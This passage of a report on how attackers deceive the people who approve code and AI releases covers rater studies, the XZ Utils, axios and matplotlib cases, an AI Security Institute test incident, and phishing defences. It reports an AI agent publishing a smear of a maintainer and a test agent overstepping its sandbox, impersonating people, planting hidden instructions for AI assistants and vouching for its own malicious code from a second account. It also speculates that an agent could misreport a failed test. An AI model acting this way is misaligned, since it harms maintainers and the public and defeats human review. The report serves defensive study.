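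Expertise helps less than one might hope when people are hurried or tired. The programming students in Wen's study still misjudged nearly half of the trained model's programs, and Anthropic's professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Hosking and colleagues recommend using either a selected group of trained, well-motivated raters or several raters per answer whose judgements are carefully combined, but they tested neither. In Hackenburg's study, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This difference is small and concerns policy opinions.

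Giving raters the source material helps only if they have time to use it. Wen's raters had the passage and were still wrong about half the time. With enough time, a rater could catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it. A real quotation that the model has taken out of context is harder to catch, because the search will find it and the rater has to read the surrounding text. In the rerun by Chandna and his colleagues, having the passage available meant that the model could raise its score by being right.

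AI assistance has the strongest measured results, but mostly for recognising dangerous commands, which is easier than judging an argument about a story. Even on this task, when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automatic check with attacks built to get past it, the check missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. To help people check answers and programs, researchers have proposed using models to write critiques, generate tests or debate each other. According to Wen and colleagues, most of this work has not been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

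One detector that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect at recognising a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on a model that had learned through ordinary rewards to mislead. A detector tested only on deception that researchers trained in deliberately may therefore give a team false confidence.

An assistant can also sway the rater. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible the answers to common-sense questions were, with and without arguments written by a language model. In the condition with the largest effect, the average rating fell in 69% of cases and rose in 2%. The researchers chose the model whose arguments four people had found most believable, so the effect may be larger than with a typical assistant. A rater who reads a model's critique before forming her own view may base her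 grade on the critique rather than on the output.

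## How have people who approve releases been attacked?

The dangerous commands that testers let through in Anthropic's experiment never ran. Maintainers of open-source software make similar decisions about code that will run on other people's computers. In two of the four cases below, malicious code reached the public. In the other two, an AI agent unsuccessfully pressured the maintainer.

### XZ Utils, 2021–2024

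For years Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained XZ Utils in his spare time. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's public mailing list, then went on to make useful contributions. Most of what happened next is still publicly available in the list's archive.

Jia Tan, probably an invented name, posed as a volunteer who wanted to help, an ordinary pretext in open source. Collin was not led to think he already knew him. Other accounts pressured Collin. In April 2022, one called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Jia Tan's changes were taking too long to be accepted. In May, another, Dennis Ens, asked whether the Java version of the software still had a maintainer. In June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer.

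Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else.

Collin had already written that Jia Tan was helping him privately and might take a larger role. By the end of June, Collin was calling him practically a co-maintainer. Jia Tan began merging changes himself around the turn of the year and published his first release in March 2023.

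Kumar and Ens look like sock puppets, though the evidence is circumstantial. Both pushed for what Jia Tan needed, and people who later searched for them found almost no trace of them outside these exchanges. It is also hard to tell how much their complaints mattered. Collin was short of time and Jia Tan was doing good work, so Collin might have shared control anyway. The complaints added social proof by making a change of maintainer look like something the users wanted.

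In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker control of many Linux machines. Nobody inside the project blocked the release, because Jia Tan had become an approver. The people who choose software for Linux distributions still had to accept it, and Jia Tan and at least one other account urged them to do so.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no part in reviewing XZ Utils, stopped the attack. He noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ, and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor was in test versions of several distributions but not in the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody publicly established who Jia Tan was in the months that followed.

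### axios, March 2026

Attackers took about two weeks to deceive Jason Saayman, lead maintainer of axios, a package that The Hacker News says has nearly 100 million downloads a week. Saayman described the deception in a post-mortem, and *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces long passages of it.

The attackers approached Saayman by posing as the founder of a real company, copying the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a Slack workspace with a plausible name. Its channels shared the company's LinkedIn posts, and its members included what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers. The attackers then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to attend. He saw a message that something on his computer was out of date, assumed it was related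 to Teams, and installed the missing item. It was a remote access trojan, malware that lets someone else control the machine. The attackers used it to steal his login for npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages.

| Time (UTC) | Event in Saayman's post-mortem |
|---|---|
| About two weeks before 31 March | The attackers begin their campaign against Saayman |
| 30 March, 05:57 | They publish a separate package on npm, which they will later attach to axios |
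| 31 March, 00:21 | They publish the first malicious version of axios |
| 31 March, about 01:00 | They publish a second one. Outsiders detect the attack and report it on the project's page, and the attackers delete the reports from Saayman's account |
| 31 March, 01:38 | Another axios contributor proposes a public warning against the bad versions, points out the deleted reports and contacts npm directly |
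| 31 March, 03:15 | The malicious versions come off npm |
| 31 March, 03:29 | The separate package comes off too |

The first malicious version was available for just under three hours. At an average of about 600,000 downloads an hour, people and automated systems would have downloaded axios about 1.7 million times in that period. Many would have requested an older version, so probably far fewer received the malware.

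The attackers used a fake founder, workspace and meeting to make one routine click seem safe to Saayman. They never asked him to approve anything, and after the click they no longer needed his approval. They also controlled the place where users would normally report a problem, so the contributor who noticed the attack went straight to npm.

The Hacker News attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. In the passages Solar Designer quotes, Saayman is more careful, saying that the method mimics one Google had documented. The methods overlap considerably, but that is weaker evidence than, say, a shared server or payment account.

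Saayman was one of many targets. According to The Hacker News, the security company Socket learned that the attackers had tried a similar approach on several other maintainers of widely used JavaScript packages, without success. They invited Pelle Wessman to record a podcast on a fake recording site. When he refused to install an app to fix an error, they asked him to type a command instead, and when he refused that too, they erased the conversation. Jean Burellier, who works on Node.js, heard from someone claiming to represent a company called Openfort. He joined two Slack workspaces and then a Teams call like Saayman's, where he declined the update and suggested another time. The attackers removed him from the workspaces and deleted the messages.

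A real business contact would have accepted the new date. These refusals do not give a success rate, though, because a maintainer who installed the software and never noticed the attack would have had nothing to report. Researcher Taylor Monahan told The Hacker News that the same people previously targeted cryptocurrency founders and investors, taking over one victim's accounts to approach the next. Maintainers are good targets for this method because they know and trust one another's account names.

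The LiteLLM compromise that exposed Mercor's contractors had begun only a week earlier, so AI companies had a new reason to care who can publish a popular package.

### matplotlib, February 2026

A few weeks before the axios attack, an AI agent tried a cruder approach on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the library as a volunteer, closed a pull request from the agent's account, MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a blog post attacking him by name.

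Rathbun was an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI model a personality and leave it to act online. It impersonated no one and did not hide that it was an AI. It complained that Shambaugh had turned it away for that reason, and tried to shame him publicly into accepting the change. In his first account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026; copy in the AI Incident Database), Shambaugh describes how the agent looked up his past contributions and personal information, presented invented details as fact, and argued that he was insecure and protecting his territory. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quotes the comment Rathbun left on the closed request, where it told Shambaugh to judge the code and not the coder.

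Jigar Kumar had made a similar argument to Collin four years earlier, that Collin himself was holding the project back. Shambaugh was in a stronger position to resist it. matplotlib already required a human who could show an understanding of any new code, so he could refuse the code without arguing about his motives. He also had fellow maintainers to consult, and they later concluded that the speed improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having. Shambaugh had written up the task to teach beginners, and he spent longer on the write-up than making the change himself would have taken.

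The attack had some effect on onlookers. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's version. This is his impression rather than a count. The news site Ars Technica then published quotations attributed to him, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh thinks the same method would already work against a more vulnerable person. This is a guess, but the XZ messages make it a reasonable one.

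It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh at first thought that probably no human had told it to write the post. In his follow-up, he says someone may have ordered the attack or written in the agent's personality file that it should retaliate. Alternatively, the agent, which could edit that file, may have started with instructions to be helpful, resourceful and opinionated, and treated the refusal as an attack on its purpose. Willison thought the attack looked like something such an agent might do unprompted, but noted that anyone can easily prompt one to do it. Anthropic (2026) calls the agent autonomous and the episode a real-world warning sign.

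The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, after he had publicly asked whoever was responsible to get in touch. This anonymous account can't settle whether the operator ordered the attack, because someone who had ordered it would have good reason to blame the software, just as someone who hadn't would. Records of the agent's instructions would be much better evidence if someone other than the operator could check them.

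Whether an agent needs to be told to harass people matters less to maintainers than to researchers. Shambaugh argues that one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people either way. The agent apologised in the thread and in another post, and kept sending requests to other projects.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caused the fourth case by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to break into. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. To measure the most the models could do, the institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber work. It says such settings have been common in tests of this kind and do not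 reflect how the public uses the models.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 during one long effort.

That agent had to break into a simulated network, and it searched the internet for anything connected with it. It found two real developers whose details happened to match and wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulation would install software that one of them maintained. So it set out to get malicious code into the real project, a network-scanning program called myNetwork. The run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*.

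The agent opened a pull request under a false name, with a working bug fix as cover for the malicious part. It emailed both developers while posing as invented people and sent them five files, two of them harmful and three meant to persuade someone to accept the change. It also left hidden instructions for any AI assistant a developer might use to read the project's messages, and tried to deceive the next such assistant with a note that the maintainer had already approved the change.

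Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer on the project's page. He wasn't a member of the project, but had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for software to work on that would improve his CV, according to the Reuters interview in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*. The agent denied this warning, edited its earlier work to look harmless, and posted from a second account, posing as a user who had checked the change and considered it safe. The first account then thanked the second for the outside opinion. Willison reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would not look coordinated.

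Demir began to doubt his conclusion, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request. Demir did not realise he was arguing with software. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters.

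AISI's first description of the incident gave most of the credit to the maintainer, who made the decision, and mentioned only that a member of the public had tested the code. After the interview, the part played by Demir, the student, seems larger. Two accounts were telling the maintainer that the change was safe, and nobody else in the thread would have contradicted them. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its security staff noticed the agent only because of unusual traffic leaving its systems, and shut down all the tests within an hour of the alert.

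#### Why the agent did it

A mistake in the instructions partly explains the agents' behaviour. Agents working on the harder of the two ranges received the text written for the easier one, SC Media reports. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this text put the intended starting point out of bounds, according to Gooding, so the agent believed that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. But some agents behaved this way even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because the institute had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well.

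The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that 17 actions against 2 is a count, not a rate, and that AISI has not shown that the two models worked under matching conditions. Comparing runs is somewhat fairer. The institute's figures imply that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) involved an unsanctioned action, against 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The faulty instructions may still have affected one model more than the other.

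AISI also cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and was not sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Two studies published on 23 October 2026 examined the last of these. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a simulation and observed how the model behaved. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

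The targets in the rebuilt test really were simulated, so the model reached the correct conclusion there, but for bad reasons. The researchers therefore focus on the reasons it gave. They recommend that testers treat such attacks as important evidence of a fault in the model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent's explanation could similarly mislead someone who reads it before approving the agent's work.

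Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic did its own analysis of the incident by restarting the original run from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the repeats, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Because these repeats started partway through the run, the 83% doesn't show much about how often a fresh run would lead to an attack. In the original tests, 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs involved no unsanctioned action.

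Outsiders have drawn different lessons. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of a rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, took it more seriously because agents from several developers had now chosen routes that their operators had not authorised. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed testing without monitoring. These views are compatible, because the agent was authorised to attack a simulated network but on its own initiative deceived strangers about who had reviewed the code.

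AISI also said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. METR does not appear to have published a review. It does have an agreement with Anthropic to investigate a separate group of incidents, in which Anthropic's models reached the internet during other tests. In one of those, Gooding notes, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to PyPI, where no maintainer had to approve it, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

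### The four cases compared

| Case | Who posed as whom | Pressure | Request | What stopped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | An attacker as a helpful volunteer; apparent sock puppets as users | Repeated complaints to a tired maintainer | A share of control | An engineer outside the project noticed slow logins | The backdoor was public for about five weeks, mostly in test versions of Linux |
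| axios, March 2026 | Attackers, reportedly North Korean, as a company founder and staff | A staged meeting with an apparent fault to fix | Installing an update | Outsiders' reports and a second contributor who contacted npm | Malicious versions were public for about three hours |
| matplotlib, February 2026 | Nobody; the agent's account was openly an AI's | A public attack on the maintainer's character | Reversing a refusal | A rule on human contributors, and the maintainer's firmness | The project did not accept the code |
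| AISI tests, July 2026 | An AI agent as a developer, a satisfied user and email correspondents | False endorsements and direct messages | Accepting malicious code | A student's warning and the maintainer's refusal | The project did not accept the code |

In three of the four cases, the first alarm came from someone the attackers had not set out to deceive. Freund, Demir and the users who reported the problem with axios had no relationship with the attackers and no wish to please them. They were also involved only by luck, because no rule required Freund to investigate a half-second delay or Demir to read a stranger's pull request.

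Both successful attacks gave the attacker the power to publish. The XZ Utils maintainer granted it, and the axios attackers stole it. The two agents instead sought approval for one change, which the maintainer could examine and reject. Four cases are too few to prove that taking over an approver works better than persuading one, and the table would not include cases in which a maintainer accepted bad code and nobody noticed.

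### Deceiving a laboratory into releasing a model

None of these attackers tried to influence an AI laboratory's decision to release a model, and neither did the people behind the frauds against data workers or the theft at Mercor. Others may have tried without the public learning of it, because open-source projects hold their discussions in public, while a laboratory that caught such an attempt could keep it secret. How such an attack might work has to be inferred from the differences between a release decision and a code merge.

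A maintainer can read the proposed lines and, if she doubts them, run them somewhere safe, as Demir did. But nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, so the people who approve its release rely on test results and colleagues' summaries of them. An attacker would therefore do better to corrupt that evidence than to argue with the approvers. Possible targets are the engineer who writes the summary, the raters who grade the safety tests, and an outside organisation that tests the model before release. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the poisoned reward model looked normal unless the secret word was present, so honest results from ordinary tests of such a system would have given an approver no reason to object.

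People who approve releases at a company are also harder to reach. Anyone with a GitHub account can send a maintainer a request, but a stranger cannot put an item on the agenda of a company's release meeting. An attacker would have to take over an employee's account or pose as an executive, as the Hong Kong fraudsters did on their video call.

Several people usually have a say in a release, but this protects the company less if they all read the same doctored summary, as when raters all read the same false announcement. If each of five approvers independently had a 60% chance of believing the summary (an illustrative figure), the chance that none of them objected would be about 8%.

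The motive is also less obvious. Someone who gets a change merged puts his own code on other people's computers, while someone who hurries a release only helps the laboratory publish its own model. A hurried release would help an attacker who had already planted a backdoor during training, or one who wanted weights that the company planned to publish. A competitor might prefer to delay a release, perhaps with an invented safety report. Insiders often have more to gain than any outsider, since their bonuses or reputations may depend on a launch. Choosing the most flattering test results is common in offices, and it becomes social engineering when someone uses false results to get a signature.

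An AI agent could have a similar effect without wanting the release. If its task is to prepare a report showing that a model meets the company's requirements, and the model fails one of them, the agent could finish the task by misreporting that test. The AISI agent deceived people for much the same reason. No published case shows an agent doing this to a laboratory's release team, but the July incident makes it more plausible than it would have seemed a year earlier.

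A false deadline would be easy to believe, because launches have real ones. An attacker posing as an executive could claim that a rival was about to announce a similar model, as often happens in the industry.

The method used against axios carries over most directly to AI releases because it bypasses the approval decision. Whoever holds the login that uploads a model's weights or opens access to it can publish without a meeting approving the release, so an attacker could target that one engineer. The extra approvers would then matter only if the system blocked publishing without them.

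The damage may also be harder to undo. The malicious versions of axios came off npm within three hours, though computers that had already installed them still needed cleaning. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close access as soon as it discovers the deception, but if it has published the weights, it can't get back the copies other people have.

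## Do security training, call-backs and stronger logins stop people from being deceived?

Protecting the login that publishes a model may matter more than teaching the account's owner to be suspicious, but most organisations start with training. They give staff a yearly course, send them imitation phishing emails, and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. In three large experiments with about 47,000 employees in total, trained staff did only slightly better than untrained staff, or no better.

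### Three experiments on training

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an experiment at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for one. The page explained the clues they had missed and included a video and quizzes, but they could close it at any time. The other half got no advice.

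The trained half did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the untrained half, and took a more dangerous step, such as entering a password, 2,730 times against 2,155. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 people who received the questionnaire completed it, so false confidence is only a plausible explanation for the worse results.

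The second experiment ran for eight months in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports the results for 19,789 full-time employees. On average, trained staff failed the phishing tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Staff who had just taken the compulsory yearly course did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

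The choice of email mattered far more than the training. A message about a password reset fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once.

More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. Staff who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who received one but did not finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although people who finished a static page of advice showed no such improvement.

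Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated the test at an American financial technology firm and made the training compulsory. Some staff watched videos and took a quiz, and others also practised on sample emails. Everyone then received one imitation phishing email. The researchers graded the emails for difficulty on a scale from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and clicks rose from 7.0% for easy ones to 15.0% for hard ones. Training made no significant difference. The click rates for each group in the table come from a Japanese summary, Head Topics' *「フィッシング対策訓練」って実効性あるの？*

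| Study | Employees | Untrained group | Clicks by trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 over 15 months | About half | 6.1% of emails, against 5.2% untrained (calculated) |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 over 8 months | About a fifth | 1.7 points lower on average |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511, one email each | 462 people | 10.6% after videos, 10.4% with exercises, against 9.8% untrained |

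The third result is weaker than its size suggests. With only 462 untrained people, chance alone could shift the comparison by nearly three points either way, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit as small as the hospital's. Such comparisons can also be unstable. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an interim poster from the same project covering about 4,000 staff, put the increase in reporting from interactive training at 37%. In the full experiment, the increase was about 11% and could easily have been due to chance.

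No randomised replication from 2026 appears to be public yet. The closest study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. It covered 19,341 staff but did not randomly assign them to training. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the click and the advice page together still seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that explicitly asked the reader to report such emails largely removed this effect, so a better page might help, if only by avoiding the harm a worse one does.

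### The training providers' reply

KnowBe4, which sells security training, supplied the hospital's yearly course. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* (Grimes), its spokesman calls such studies limited and says they never run campaigns the way the company recommends, with training and tests at least once a month. He admits to a bias, but says the share of people who click falls from more than 30% to under 5% among KnowBe4's customers.

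The hospital sent a test every month, but only the people who failed it got that month's lesson. Grimes is therefore right that none of these experiments tested frequent training for everyone. His own figures can't show whether such training works, because they have no untrained group for comparison. IT-Online's *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (2026) reports KnowBe4's latest results for Africa, where the share of employees likely to fall for a test dropped from 35.9% to 7.4% in a year. A company could get a drop of that size even if nobody learned anything, if its first test was an email like the hospital's holiday notice and its last was one like the hospital's password reset.

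Figures from Pistachio, another provider, illustrate the problem. Across 648 organisations, clicks rose for the first six months while the tests became harder and more frequent, then fell by 27% by the twelfth month, according to Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026). The data did not cover exactly the same organisations at each stage. Providers also disagree with one another. Phished's *Traditional phishing training doesn’t work* (2025) welcomes the hospital study, then advertises the company's own email protection.

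### Warnings and easy reporting

Two cheaper measures, a short and a detailed warning on suspicious emails, did better in Lain's experiment. The company put the short warning, which said that the email looked suspicious, on the imitation emails sent to a third of the staff, and the detailed one on those sent to another third. Staff without warnings clicked 3,964 times, against 1,427 with the short warning and 1,289 with the detailed one. The test overstated the benefit of warnings, because the company added them only to its own imitation emails, so staff could learn that a warning meant a test. In real use, a filter also has to flag an email as suspicious before a warning can appear. A false announcement posted from a stolen account in a rating project's chat would probably carry no warning.

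The company also added a button for reporting suspicious emails. On average, about 10% of the reports on an imitation email arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30–40% within half an hour. Staff kept using the button for all 15 months, and those told that their reports were correct reported more. In the last five months, staff reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns, which had sent the company 28,830 emails.

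John Wilson, a researcher at the security company Fortra, argues in Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026) that a reporting button can also overwhelm the people who read the reports, and he prefers to judge training by clicks. At the company Lain studied, nearly half of the reported emails from outside the exercise were harmless, but software sorted most of them and staff had to examine only about 1.5 a day. In Fortra's own tests, only one recipient in ten reported the imitation email, which suggests that too few reports are the more common problem.

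Reporting is most useful against attacks that must reach many people. If a false instruction goes to 100 raters and each independently has a 7.6% chance of reporting it, the lowest rate for any group in Lain's study, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99.9%. A saboteur who wants to change ratings must reach many raters and so faces this risk, while an attacker who spends two weeks on one maintainer does not.

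### How a phishing-resistant login works

Many companies protect accounts with a password and a short code from a phone. An attacker can get past both with a fake copy of the login page. The victim types the password and code into the copy, and the attacker's software enters them on the real site before the code expires. Kits that do this are cheap, according to Wilson.

A phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a hardware security key, leaves the victim with nothing to type in. It works as follows:

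1. When the user registers, her device creates a pair of linked keys for that one site. The site keeps the public key. The private key stays on the device or in the user's password manager, filed under the site's address.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number.
3. The browser passes the number to the device, along with the address of the site it is really connected to.
4. The device looks for a key for that address. If it finds one, it asks the user for a fingerprint, PIN or touch, and signs the number and the address together.
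5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that the number and address are its own.

On a fake site, the browser reports the fake address, and the device has no key for it, so the login fails even if the user fully believes the site is real. Passing on a random number from the real site doesn't help the attackers, because any signature made on their page would contain the wrong address.

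In the summer of 2022, similar text messages deceived employees at both Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, and Twilio, a communications company. Cloudflare wrote that August that at least 76 of its employees had received messages leading to a false login page, and that three had entered their passwords. The attackers could not get in because every employee had to use a hardware key. At Twilio, the attackers reached customers' data. The comparison is rough, because it relies on the companies' own accounts and the companies differed in other ways.

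NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, revised in 2025, define phishing resistance as protection that does not rely on the user's vigilance. Codes that a person types in do not qualify. At the middle of the three security levels, a service must offer at least one phishing-resistant option, and federal agencies must require their staff and contractors to use one. At the highest level, everyone must use a phishing-resistant login with a private key that cannot be copied off the device. NIST has also stopped accepting phone prompts where the user only compares two codes and taps "approve", since people tend to approve without comparing.

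Private companies can ignore these rules, and many are far from meeting them. *'The gap was not the awareness'* (Sataua, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly one in four security professionals said that even ordinary multi-factor login, which requires a second proof besides the password, was optional at their company.

### Where a stronger login does not help

Malicious software on a user's computer can bypass the login by waiting until she has signed in and then acting as her, or by stealing the token that keeps her signed in. That is why installing a single "update" did so much damage in the axios case. The fake page in the Cloudflare attack would also have tried to install remote-control software, which a hardware key would not have stopped, but Cloudflare says nobody got that far.

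A login also doesn't check whether the person using it has been deceived. A rater who follows a false rule and a maintainer who merges a harmful change have both signed in correctly. The XZ Utils attacker published from an account that the project had knowingly authorized to do so. Some newer attacks send victims to the real site and persuade them to approve the attacker's device there, so the address is correct and the login works as designed.

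Account recovery is another weak point. If a service still accepts a text-message code when someone claims to have lost a security key, attackers will ask the user for that code. If its help desk resets logins for a convincing caller, as at MGM, they will phone the help desk. Platforms that pay contractors should expect many genuine recovery requests, because contractors use their own phones and sometimes lose or replace them.

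### Confirming through a second channel

Someone who receives an unusual request can check it with the apparent sender through a channel she already knew, such as a number in the staff directory or a conversation in another system, and act only if the sender confirms it. An attacker would then have to control both channels. *Warum Anti-Phishing-Seminare fast nie etwas bringen*, a German article critical of training, recommends this check for changes of bank details, along with a second person's approval for payments. Neither the article nor any of the field experiments above measures how often the check prevents a loss, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

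Two reported attacks that used cloned voices failed. LastPass, which makes a password manager, wrote in April 2024 that an employee had received WhatsApp calls, texts and a voicemail imitating its chief executive's voice. The employee found the channel and the urgency odd, ignored the messages and reported them. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had doubted a caller who sounded like the chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up. A question like that works only between people who know each other, so it would not help a rater who has never spoken to her manager. An attacker who has read the right messages may also know the answer.

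The fraudsters arranged the video call that reassured the finance worker in Hong Kong, so it was not an independent check. If he had phoned the finance chief on a number he already had, he would probably have reached the real one, however good the imitation on the screen. Replying to a suspicious email or calling the number in it has the same weakness, because the sender supplied those contact details.

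Checking a request through a familiar channel can fail if an attacker has taken over that channel, as the axios attackers did with the project's own page. Strangers' opinions are an even weaker check, since one person or agent can run several accounts. Calling the sender also won't uncover the deception when the sender is who he claims to be, like a volunteer who has contributed for two years under one name.

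### Making urgent requests wait

A cooling-off rule sets a minimum delay before anyone acts on certain requests, such as a change of bank details, a new administrator or a sudden reversal of the rating rules. The delay removes the advantage of a false deadline, provided that nobody can waive it based on a message alone, since someone posing as an executive will ask for an exception. Similarly, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 more hours if they suspect fraud since October 2024. No published field experiment appears to show how many deceptions such a delay prevents in a workplace.

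The data on reporting give an indirect reason to expect some benefit from a delay. In the experiment by Rozema and Davis, someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36–55% of the combinations of email and staff group. In the rest, someone clicked first or no one reported it. A delay would give slower reporters time to warn others. If a false rule went to 100 raters and they reported it at the rates and speeds in Lain's study, two or three reports would arrive in the first half hour, before anyone had applied the rule.

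Delay also seems to hurt attackers, since those who staged a meeting for Jean Burellier broke off contact when he proposed another time. But waiting does little unless someone uses the time to check. A victim sworn to secrecy may spend it worrying alone, and the XZ Utils attacker was patient enough to outlast any reasonable delay.

### Do these results apply to contractors?

The people in these experiments were mostly salaried employees using company email. Ho and colleagues removed temporary users from their data, and Rozema and Davis studied full-time staff. No comparable experiment has tested data labellers or raters, so what follows is inference.

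The training results probably apply to contract raters too, and may even overstate how much training would help them. Hospital staff closed the advice page within seconds, even though reading it would not have reduced their pay. Contractors on piece rates would be reading it unpaid. They also change projects often, and newcomers seem to be at particular risk. In a year-long study at a European company, failures rose whenever new staff arrived, and those staff made a large share of the mistakes until they had finished compulsory training, according to Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025). They may have improved because of the training or because they had learned what normal messages there look like. A rater whose project ends after two days has little time for either.

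At the company Lain studied, branch staff who spent the day in a single specialised program had work somewhat like a rater's. They fell for more phishing emails than any other group and reported only 7.6%, compared with 22% for office workers who used computers more broadly. Contractors might report even less, since the reporting button was part of an email program that the company controlled, and most raters get their instructions elsewhere.

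The hospital's least successful email, which warned staff that their account had been suspended, may understate the risk to raters. Only 1.8% of staff clicked, but a hospital employee who loses access to email still gets her salary. Suspension stops a rater's pay, so a similar message sent to raters might get many more clicks.

Checking also costs contractors more than it costs staff. Suppose a rater earns $20 an hour and needs 15 minutes to confirm an odd instruction. If one odd instruction in a hundred is false, she loses $500 in pay to catch it, although following it would have cost her nothing, because the developer pays for the task either way. These numbers are illustrative, but the imbalance exists wherever checking is unpaid. The exception is a threat to her own bank details, where she would bear the loss herself.

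Phishing-resistant logins suit this workforce best because they require no judgement and almost no time. Most recent phones and laptops can store a passkey, so a platform doesn't have to mail hardware keys to thousands of homes, though some workers share a computer or own an old one. Passkeys would also make it a little harder to rent out an account, but the owner could still add the renter's device. The platform doesn't control what else runs on workers' devices, and a contractor who must install several unfamiliar apps to start work is unlikely to spot a malicious one.

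Of the three defenses, call-backs transfer least well to people who label, grade and approve AI outputs. A call-back requires a contact the worker already trusts and someone who answers, and a rater whose team lead has "No DMs!" on his profile has neither. A maintainer with no employer is better off because he can often reach colleagues through a project's public pages, but he has no security team to call either.

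## What protections do rating companies and release teams use, and what do they cost?

A rater can check an odd instruction only if her company has given her someone to ask. Mercor lists the project lead's contact details in the onboarding document attached to each contract on its website. But it also says that only a project's "DRI" (usually short for directly responsible individual) can confirm or approve changes to the project, and elsewhere it refers contractors to project leads, Points of Contact and SPLs. A newcomer may not know which of these people can change the rating rules.

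### Official channels

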